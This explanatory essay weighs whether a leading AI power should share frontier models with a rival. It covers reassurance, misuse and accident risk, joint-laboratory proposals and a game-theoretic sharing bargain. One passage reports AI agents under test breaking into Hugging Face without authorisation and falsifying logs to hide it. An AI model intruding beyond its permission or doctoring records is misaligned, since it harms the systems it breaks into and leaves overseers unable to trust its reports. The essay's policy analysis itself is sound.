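# Sharing frontier AI with a rival power: reassurance gained against catastrophic risk added

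## What sharing means and why it cuts both ways

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, US companies make the strongest of them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. The leading state can keep its best models for itself and its allies, or it can share some of them, or some of what goes into them, with its rival. Keeping them may frighten the rival into racing to catch up, skipping safety tests, or attacking before the gap grows. Sharing them gives dangerous capabilities to a government whose precautions may be weaker than the leader's, and perhaps to others after that.

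Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Such harm could come from misuse, an accident, or a war that AI helped to start. Sharing frontier AI with a rival might make a war or a reckless race less likely but misuse or an accident more likely. Whether sharing lowers the total risk depends on the size of each effect, which is why people who fear the same outcome disagree about it.

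### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose two neighbouring states have no intention of attacking each other. One trains a model to find flaws in the software of its own power grid so that engineers can repair them. The other learns that the model exists but cannot see what it is for, and a model that finds flaws in one grid will find them in another. So the second state rushes to build its own and drops the months of testing it had planned. The first state now sees a rival hurrying a cyber weapon into service, and it hurries too.

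The argument between Washington and Beijing over slowing AI down runs along similar lines. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, urged US companies to slow their frontier work, and wrote that democracies should meanwhile keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer; the policies on offer implied that a larger lead was always better. From Beijing, a lead with no stated limit is hard to distinguish from a bid for permanent superiority. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium China, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk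 seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) starts from the view that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

The laggard (the state behind) has most reason to fear that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A government that expects this may consider a preventive attack, one that aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. It would reason that, although it is already weaker than it would like, it will be weaker still next year.

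Reassurance is action that makes a rival less likely to believe that a state intends, or will be able, to harm it. The easiest form is a public statement. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", though he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But a government that did mean to strangle China would say the same thing. Theorists therefore look for a costly signal, an act that shows a state's intentions because a hostile state would not find it worthwhile. Handing over a frontier model might be such an act, and much of the interest in sharing comes from that possibility.

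The case for reassurance assumes that the lagging state's fear of domination is at least partly mistaken. If the leading state does intend to dominate, or the lagging state would use shared AI to do so, their interests conflict, and reassurance will either fail or help the state seeking to dominate.

### The forms sharing can take

People use "sharing AI" for very different acts. The most complete is handing over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A rival with the weights and enough computing power becomes a new holder, an actor able to run the model without another's permission. It can also alter the model, including by removing its safeguards (the training, filters, monitoring and security that keep a model from being misused, stolen or acting against instructions), and the leader can never take the weights back.

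An attack in July 2026 illustrates the value of that independence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his team when it sought their help with the defence, so the team fought off the attack with an open model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Nobody in China had to approve that use, and nobody there could have prevented it. An attacker with the same model weights would have the same freedom. Shared weights lose their military value as the leader moves on to better models, but a model that could help someone design a pathogen when it was shared can still do so five years later.

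Under hosted access, the model stays on the leader's computers, so the leader can monitor the rival's use and quickly cut it off. But the leader cannot recover the answers the rival has already collected, which can be used for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one. Fear of distillation is part of why the leading American laboratories do not open even their older models, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Hosted access also carries a risk for the rival. A defence ministry that sends questions to another power's servers reveals what it is working on, so it would probably keep its most sensitive work off them.

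Sharing research findings shows the rival which designs and training methods work and which dead ends to avoid, so it can build its own strong models sooner. The leader cannot take this knowledge back. How much the rival gains depends on whether it has the chips and engineers to use the findings, and a state short of chips may gain less from them than from a finished model.

A leader could also share only safety methods, such as ways to test a model for dangerous abilities, monitor its behavior, and protect its weights from theft. This would lower the rival's chance of accidents without giving it much more power. The leader could not take the knowledge back, but would seldom want to. However, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

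Finally, two states could run a laboratory together, which some advocates have proposed as a way to end the race. The rival would share in everything the laboratory produced. The leader could leave and stop sharing new work, but the rival's scientists would keep what they had learned. President Trump raised this objection in late September 2026, saying that the Chinese would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*.

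### Two ways to calm a rival, three ways to add risk

A state can fear what a rival wants or what the rival will be able to do, and sharing might work on either fear.

Sharing might reveal the leader's intentions. If the leader gives up something that a state bent on domination would surely keep, the laggard has reason to rethink what the leader wants. For this purpose, how much the leader sacrifices matters more than how useful the laggard finds what it receives. The laggard also has to notice the sacrifice and interpret it correctly.

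Sharing might instead reassure the laggard by removing the lead it feared. A laggard with equally good models would not need to trust the leader, because a hostile leader would no longer have the means to coerce it. This requires the leader to share much more. Sharing a year-old model leaves most of the gap in place, and even a leader that hands over its best model will reopen the gap within months if it keeps training in private.

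Sharing adds danger in three ways. Misuse is intentional harm, as when the rival's government, or someone inside it with access, uses the model for a cyberattack or to build a weapon. An accident is harm the operators did not intend, as when the model pursues its task by means nobody authorised. Onward spread happens when copies or know-how pass from the rival to others by theft, sale or publication, and those others can then misuse the model or have accidents of their own.

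Accidents have already happened. The nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. This happened during a safety exercise at one of the world's best-funded developers. A second state would not necessarily do worse with the same model, but it would start with less experience of it. Onward spread is a particular concern with China because Chinese developers routinely publish their models. Unless Beijing forbade it, a Chinese company could build a system on shared American weights and release it for anyone to download for free. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident might turn Beijing against open releases. Judging by Beijing's conduct over COVID-19, Schaefer expects it would then close itself off rather than tell others what had happened.

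The forms of sharing that reassure a rival most also tend to add the most danger. A copy of the weights reassures a rival because the leader cannot switch it off in a crisis, but for the same reason the leader cannot stop the rival from misusing it. Hosted access lets the leader intervene, so the rival knows it could lose the service when it needs it most. Safety methods add the least danger, but sharing them leaves the lead where it was and, because the leader gives up little, reveals little about its aims. The pattern is not exact, and a clever arrangement might provide more reassurance with less danger. How good any bargain is depends on three things that informed people disagree about: whether a rival would feel safer, whether a smaller lead makes a race safer, and how much danger one more holder of the technology adds.

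### The United States and China in late 2026

American companies withhold their strongest systems from China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which the Manhattan Institute describes as the global default for developers who want a model they can download and modify. By Trivium's count, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now have a Chinese base model.

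So China, the state that is behind, gives its models away to everyone, including its rival. Publishing a model weaker than the best American ones gives the American government little that it lacks, and it wins China users abroad. China also uses openness in its diplomacy. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China tells poorer countries that AI should be spread widely and not controlled by a handful of American firms. Washington's sharing is meant for friendly countries. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes the G7 governments' discussions in June of "trusted partner" access to American models.

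Diplomacy between the United States and China has addressed the risks of AI but not the sharing of the technology itself. After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's new term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

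The incident channel is an attempt at reassurance without sharing AI capability, but it still needs rules for reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classes the arrangement among confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. According to the article, the arrangement doesn't restrain AI development or change the balance of AI power, and it has no means of enforcement or verification.

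The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone after he had long argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Neither government has explained how that would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

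In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that China's own record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little detail. The post also cites an article published a few days earlier in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days.

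No government has publicly offered to share its frontier models with a rival. Xi has come nearest to asking. Yadav's *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'* reports that he said in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes Trump's answer that week: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The closest thing to a transfer that Washington permits is the sale of chips, and it withholds the best ones. Trump said in November that he wanted China to have only "older chips". The most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under an approved licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says that they have ordered few of them while they try to build their own.

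## The case for sharing to end the race

Selling older chips and opening an incident channel both leave the American lead in place. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argue that the two countries should eliminate that lead. They made the case in two essays in the spring of 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched some of the best American models and prompted calls in Washington to race harder.

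Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the closer two powers are in a race, the stronger the case for a truce. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the start, should probably run. If both runners are at the start, they should call the race off if they can.

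One objection is that an AI race has no finish line, and a lead may grow because each advance speeds up the next. Goldstein and Salib accept that a state well ahead in such a race has reason to press on, but they answer that two states that are level gain little from extra effort because each can match the other. The argument therefore appeals least to the leading state, which would have to do the sharing. An American official who thinks that the United States is comfortably ahead, and that AI will soon accelerate its own development, could accept the whole argument and still keep racing.

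### One laboratory, two models

A treaty that limits missiles frees money for schools and hospitals. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, point out that AI disarmament would bring no such economic benefit. The models with military uses are the same general-purpose models from which both countries expect new medicines, faster science and economic growth. Goldstein and Salib conclude that neither country would give these models up.

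Unlike a missile, a trained model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. The leading power could let its rival catch up immediately by sending the weights of a new model, and could do the same with every later model. If both sides expected this, neither could hope to dominate the other through better AI.

The laggard would have no reason to believe a promise to share, because the leader could train a better model in secret and send the second-best one. The laggard couldn't tell the difference, so it would keep racing.

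Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint laboratory that merges the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. In their first sketch, it would have one American and one Chinese chief executive, and the two countries would share control and profits equally. Both governments would put their AI money into it, so that it could hire the best researchers from each country and assemble the world's largest stock of computing power. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead of every other developer, each country would know that using the laboratory's models kept it at the frontier.

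The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. Otherwise, the shared model would be much less useful to the country with less compute. A state with one ten-thousandth of its rival's compute can run only one ten-thousandth as many copies. The split would be a major concession for the United States, which would have to reverse its export controls on chips as well as share the model.

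The design reduces the secrecy problem but does not remove it. Each government would need to be confident only that nobody had a better model than the joint one, so neither would have to see inside every laboratory in the other country. Goldstein and Salib think this is feasible because the strongest models need industrial sites too large to hide. They point to New START, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces, although its checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. However, a government could comply in every visible way while its companies kept their best training methods secret. A company with better methods needs fewer chips for the same result, so inspectors who count chips would miss its advantage.

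Most current policy advice is against sharing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise keeping access to American models off the agenda of the talks with Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led project with allies and describes an invitation to adversaries as unlikely. These judgments make it doubtful that governments will build the laboratory soon, but they leave open whether it would work.

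### Removing the reason to hurry

The joint laboratory is also meant to make AI development safer. Suppose a developer finishes training a model, and its engineers ask for three more months to test whether it reliably follows instructions. If a rival is two months behind, the developer loses its lead by waiting. But the delay doesn't weaken the developer's position relative to that rival if the rival will receive the model as soon as it is ready. Goldstein and Salib argue that in a race each side will spend less on keeping AI under control for fear of falling behind, and that a joint laboratory could take more care.

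*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task, assume that it would let its owner overpower any other military. But a system that powerful would also threaten its maker if the maker lost control of it. It would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest to keep. Racing would also take away the time needed to learn how to control it.

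Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Reassurance can work in that situation, but it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to race whatever the other does. However, Katzke and Futerman want states to provide reassurance through verified restraint, not by sharing models, so their argument helps the case for sharing only if restraint proves harder to agree on than sharing.

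A more modest version leaves AI development mostly to the United States. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that if allies and even adversaries could enjoy the security benefits of advanced AI without building it themselves, an American project and its competitor might avoid a race in which both cut corners.

How much sharing would improve safety depends on why developers are rushing. American developers compete with one another for customers, staff and investors, and an agreement with Beijing would leave that competition in place. If fear of China accounts for only a small part of the pressure to skip tests, sharing with China can remove only that part. A joint laboratory that took over most of the frontier work in both countries would reduce the pressure further, but it would have to end the independence of companies now worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

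### A bargain that enforces itself

No court could hold either government to a promise to share. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to find out when two self-interested states would keep such a promise anyway. The public text is a draft from July 2022 marked "Preliminary". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Stafford worked, gives the same findings on its page for the paper. No journal version seems to have followed, because a list of Trager's publications from CERIS, a Belgian institute, names a journal for most of his papers but not for this one.

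The players are two states, one of which starts with more knowledge of AI. The gap between them is a number of discoveries, not of months. Both are trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough so large that it changes the strategic situation for good. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. The game runs in periods, and in each period the same things happen:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 unit.
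2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability *ν*. It may also cause a failure, with probability *φ*, and every failure costs both states *λ*.
3. Both states learn whether a discovery has produced the breakthrough. Each discovery that goes beyond what anyone knew before has a probability *θ* of doing so.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of the difference to hand over.

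A failure is the shared harm that can result when someone first uses a risky new technology, whether by accident, through misuse or by unsettling relations between states. One of the paper's examples is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped out more than a trillion dollars of share value. Failures come only from new research. Stafford and Trager assume that knowledge the leader hands over carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

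Each state also gains *α*/2 per period from a discovery that both hold, while a discovery that only the leader holds gives the leader *α*. In every period after the breakthrough, the state that reached it first gains *τ* and the other loses *κ*. A payoff one period from now is worth a fraction *δ* of the same payoff today.

If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they race. Under the bargain, the laggard gives up research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it hands over one older one, so the gap stays the same. Once the leader makes the breakthrough, it shares nothing more. If the leader ever fails to share before then, or the laggard ever does research, both states race from then on, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. While the bargain lasts, the leader is sure of arriving first, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing research. Both suffer fewer failures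 because only one of them is experimenting.

### The bargain in numbers

Stafford and Trager give an example in which research succeeds with probability 0.4 and one new discovery in ten brings the breakthrough. Each state that does research causes expected harm of 0.25 per period to itself and 0.25 to the other. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. A payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now.

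With that discount, an income of 1 per period forever is worth 20 today. So a discovery is worth 18 to a leader that keeps it secret and 9 to each state if the leader shares it. Sharing one therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 9. On average the leader makes ten discoveries, shares nine and keeps the tenth, which is the breakthrough.

With these values, the model gives the amounts below, in units of one period's research cost. A positive number means the state does better by keeping the bargain than by breaking it and starting a race.

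| Gap in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.3 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | Both keep the bargain |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

The bargain is worth about −2.4 to the laggard at every gap, because the laggard always receives the same flow of discoveries and always finishes second. It would prefer that nobody did any research, which would be worth 0. But it accepts the bargain when it is two discoveries behind, where a race is worth −4.7, and chooses to race when it is one behind, where a race is worth +1.7.

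By breaking the bargain, the leader avoids the loss of 9 from its next gift. But it loses about 6.7 from the race that follows, however far ahead it is, because the laggard causes failures of its own and learns slightly faster than it would from a leader that keeps its last discovery. The risk that the laggard overtakes it adds a loss of 5.5 at a gap of one, 3.1 at a gap of two and 1.7 at a gap of three. At a gap of three, the total loss from racing is about 8.4, which is less than 9, so the leader stops sharing.

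### Why the gap must be neither too large nor too small

Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for a pattern in which sharing ends the race only when the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close. It appears when everyday discoveries are valuable enough that even a laggard too far behind to win would keep doing research. A leader far ahead then has little to fear from the laggard and no reason to share technology in exchange for its restraint, while a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up.

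When everyday discoveries are worth less, a large gap between the two states prevents a race, because either the laggard drops out on its own or the leader shares to avoid the laggard's accidents. When everyday discoveries are worth too much, both states race regardless of the gap.

Surprisingly, a higher cost of losing can make a sharing deal possible. When Stafford and Trager cut that cost from 4 to 1, the laggard is willing to deal at every gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share at any gap. Raising the cost to 10 in the same equations moves the workable range outward, to gaps of three and four, because a leader that greatly fears losing will share to prevent a race even with a fairly distant rival.

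A bigger lead can therefore rule out a deal. If American export controls widen the gap, they may improve the terms China would accept, but Washington may no longer want to offer a deal. Nobody knows, though, whether a lead of some months corresponds to a gap of one, two or five units of knowledge. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a unit, but suggest that a leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or particular milestones on a schedule.

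### Why sharing can hold where payments fail

Either side could break a deal in which the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and resume research. If it paid in instalments, the laggard would fall further behind with every discovery the leader made, until it would stay out of the race even without the money. The leader would then stop paying.

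The laggard can foresee this, so it would leave the deal just before that point, while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and stop paying a little earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither side signs in the first place. Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant. The laggard can always go back to racing with the same prospects as before, and the leader keeps sharing because that threat remains.

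Stafford and Trager find cases in which either sharing or payment can end the race, and others in which only payment can. Sharing has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. They also mention hosted access as a substitute for money. By their logic, it should work like a payment, because the laggard benefits from the service while its own ability to race declines.

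### Cheating, and how much it matters

Either side could cheat. The laggard could do research in secret while collecting the leader's discoveries. Stafford and Trager test this by assuming that the secret research stays hidden unless it causes a failure. For some values of the model's parameters, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. For others, cheating doesn't benefit the laggard, especially when the breakthrough is far away or failures are likely or damaging. Secret research then brings heavy losses and rarely wins the race.

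If the leader can conceal its discoveries, the laggard can't demand one gift per discovery, so the bargain becomes a fixed schedule with one gift every few periods. This arrangement is fragile because a leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing left to give when a gift is due, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or acting in bad faith. The arrangement still holds for some parameter values when the chance that any one discovery brings the breakthrough is low. The leader also gains less from hiding discoveries than it might seem, because the laggard has already conceded the breakthrough and selling products based on the discoveries reveals them.

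These results come from numerical computation, and in each case only one side cannot observe the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model of two firms, with no sharing. In that model, restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

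### The precedent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), from which the paper takes its title, checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons. Its inspections support the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and all parties agreed to exchange civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see the same trade in the treaty as in their model, with nuclear power corresponding to everyday AI and the bomb to the breakthrough.

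The negotiations give this reading some support. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Those states objected to a permanent division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in late 1967, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because the objectors were close enough to the bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough from it to settle for reactors. Today, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

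Dane Swango, a scholar they cite, disputes this history. He argues that the United States did not commit itself to helping states that renounced the bomb when it ratified the treaty. Military alliances also kept some states from building the bomb. Trager himself notes in *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* that scholars dispute whether the regime has done more harm than good by spreading civilian nuclear know-how.

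The larger difficulty is that the treaty was not a bargain between the main rivals. It required weaker states to stay behind, many of them under an ally's protection, and let the Soviet Union and China keep their weapons. A bargain over frontier AI would require China to stay behind, as the treaty required of Egypt. Enforcement would also differ. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the IAEA can inspect and report, but the power to punish lies with the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so an AI agency with the same design could not discipline either of them. A deal between them would have to be self-enforcing, as it is in the model.

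### What the model leaves out

In Stafford and Trager's model, a race is more dangerous only because two states are experimenting instead of one. They do not model spending on safety. They say in a footnote that a deal that stops one state from competing would also ease the pressure to cut corners, but this is not a result of the model.

In the model, the leader also keeps the breakthrough, which is the riskiest technology, and shares only older discoveries that it has already tested. The recipient can't misuse what it receives, lose it to thieves or pass it on. All of these could happen after a real transfer of frontier weights, so the model is not evidence that such a transfer would be safe. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that treating knowledge as a quantity to hand over is too simple, since a recipient also needs the evidence behind a finding and a framework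 for using it.

The model also leaves out war and sabotage, and it ends at the breakthrough. The losing state suffers a permanent loss but cannot attack beforehand, although preventive attack is one of the main dangers that sharing should reduce. The model also excludes the welfare of other countries. Stafford and Trager note that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban might be better for humanity than a bargain between two states.

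Stafford and Trager's bargain is almost the reverse of the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib want the gap between the two sides to disappear so that neither can dominate. Stafford and Trager's deal depends on a gap, because the laggard gets a share of the ordinary benefits in return for accepting that the leader will win. Salib has since argued that China will not agree to permanent second place. If so, it would probably refuse this deal. Evidence that the knowledge-sharing bargain could hold therefore does little to support the joint laboratory, which has no comparable model behind it.

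### When rivals can steal the lead

*Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, an informal online post by Jordan, makes a related argument by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model as soon as it was trained, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and few would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever reached the most powerful AI first could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Each improvement in security moves the world towards the second extreme, making winning more valuable to the leader and losing more frightening to the laggard.

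By this logic, the risk of theft should mean there is little racing now. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that the leading laboratories are not protected against a state that makes them a priority target. Yet Jordan notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round and finds this puzzling. The prospect of theft has not discouraged investment much so far, perhaps because investors expect a few months' head start to pay for itself, or because they think a thief without enough chips could make little use of a stolen model.

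Theft could also speed a race up. If a laggard stole a model that was good at AI research, its own work would accelerate, and the leader, having lost its margin, would have reason to tighten security and rush to build the next model. Jordan sets misuse aside and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse. Theft also doesn't reassure the laggard as deliberate sharing could, because the leader hasn't chosen to give anything up and the laggard learns nothing about its intentions. And a laggard that has stolen one model can't count on stealing the next, so it has good reason to keep building its own.

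## The case against sharing: more holders and a lost safety margin

Jordan's argument about theft sets misuse aside. Opponents of sharing usually start with misuse, because a model that could help someone design a pathogen becomes harder to contain once a second government can run it. They also think a lead is good for safety, since a leader who is months ahead has time to test its models before using them.

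### Deterring states, denying terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a prominent case for keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, at the time. The paper treats a rival great power and a terrorist group as different problems.

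A great power has a government, cities and data centres to lose, so threats can restrain it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if the United States or China tried to gain permanent superiority through AI, the other would sabotage the attempt, perhaps by corrupting the training process, disabling the power supply or, at the extreme, bombing the data centres. Since both sides know this, neither should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Terrorists are less predictable, and threats may not restrain them, so the main protection is to keep dangerous capabilities from them.

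In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a similar group could do with instructions from an AI model for designing, making and spreading a pathogen. They think attackers have the advantage both with pathogens, which multiply while researchers are still looking for a cure, and against power grids and water systems, which often run software that nobody has patched for years. They would let a technology spread widely where defenders have the advantage.

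They propose that governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, with licences and inspections, and that chips have built-in features to report their location and shut down if someone moves them. Developers would protect model weights against terrorists and against employees who might publish them on principle. States would agree never to release the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist's skill.

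None of this requires keeping such models from China. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure weights against a superpower. Doing so could take years and would mean removing much of the workforce, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They recommend a world in which several responsible states hold models that could be turned into weapons. They want Beijing to guard its chips for the same reason that Washington helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

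This argument therefore counts against sharing with China mainly if China would let the technology spread further. Chinese developers readily publish their models, so sharing without a firm promise of secrecy could make the technology available to everyone. If Beijing made such a promise and kept it, much of the objection would disappear.

Hendrycks and colleagues would still see little need to share frontier AI, because a rival that can sabotage a bid for domination has less reason to fear such a bid. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that this protection is reliable. They note that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. If sabotage is unreliable, the laggard again has reason to fear domination.

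The political scientist James Fearon gives another reason to think that fear exaggerated. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a far superior AI could not give its owner a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike. Nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Fearon expects the main threat to come from AI that helps individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, sharing would ease a mostly mistaken fear while adding to a real danger. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear can still cause an attack. He lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to prevent one.

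### Counting the holders

Suppose each holder of a model has the same chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, and the holders don't affect one another. The chance that all *n* holders avoid causing one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one holder causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance per holder | 1 holder | 2 holders | 3 holders | 5 holders |
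|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 67.2% |

When each holder is fairly safe, the total risk of catastrophe grows almost in proportion to the number of holders, so a second holder nearly doubles it. A new holder adds less risk when the existing ones are very dangerous, because a catastrophe is already likely. Adding a rival with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe raises the total by about 5 percentage points if the leader's own chance is 1%, but by only 2.5 points if the leader's chance is 50%. People who think the leader will probably lose control of AI therefore have less reason to object to a second holder than people who trust the leader.

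In practice, some holders are more careful than others, and the most careless one can account for most of the risk. If four careful holders each carry a 1% risk and one careless holder carries a 10% risk, the total is 13.5%. Making the four careful holders perfectly safe would lower it only to 10%, while making the careless one as careful as the others would lower it to 4.9%. The strength of the case against sharing with China therefore depends heavily on how careful China would be, which depends partly on the safeguards its developers use.

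The holders may also fail for the same reason, since a hidden flaw in one model threatens everyone running a copy of it. Suppose each holder's 5% risk comes partly from a 3% chance that the shared model has a fatal flaw, and the rest comes from the holder's own mistakes. Two holders then face a total risk of about 7%, rather than the 9.8% they would face if their risks were independent. If the flaw were the only danger, a second holder would add no risk.

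The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but advocates of sharing claim that sharing would lower it. Suppose a race gives the leader a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If sharing lets both sides slow down until each has a 2% chance, the combined risk falls to about 4%. If it only lowers each side's chance to 4%, the combined risk rises to 7.8%. China already builds its own frontier models, so there is more than one holder even without sharing. Refusing to share delays when China gets a model of a given strength, unless the leader has secrets that China could never work out for itself.

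### The least cautious holder decides

With more holders, more people could also make an honest mistake. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, where any one member can take an action that affects the rest. If each member acts on personal judgment, the group will take the action more often than it should.

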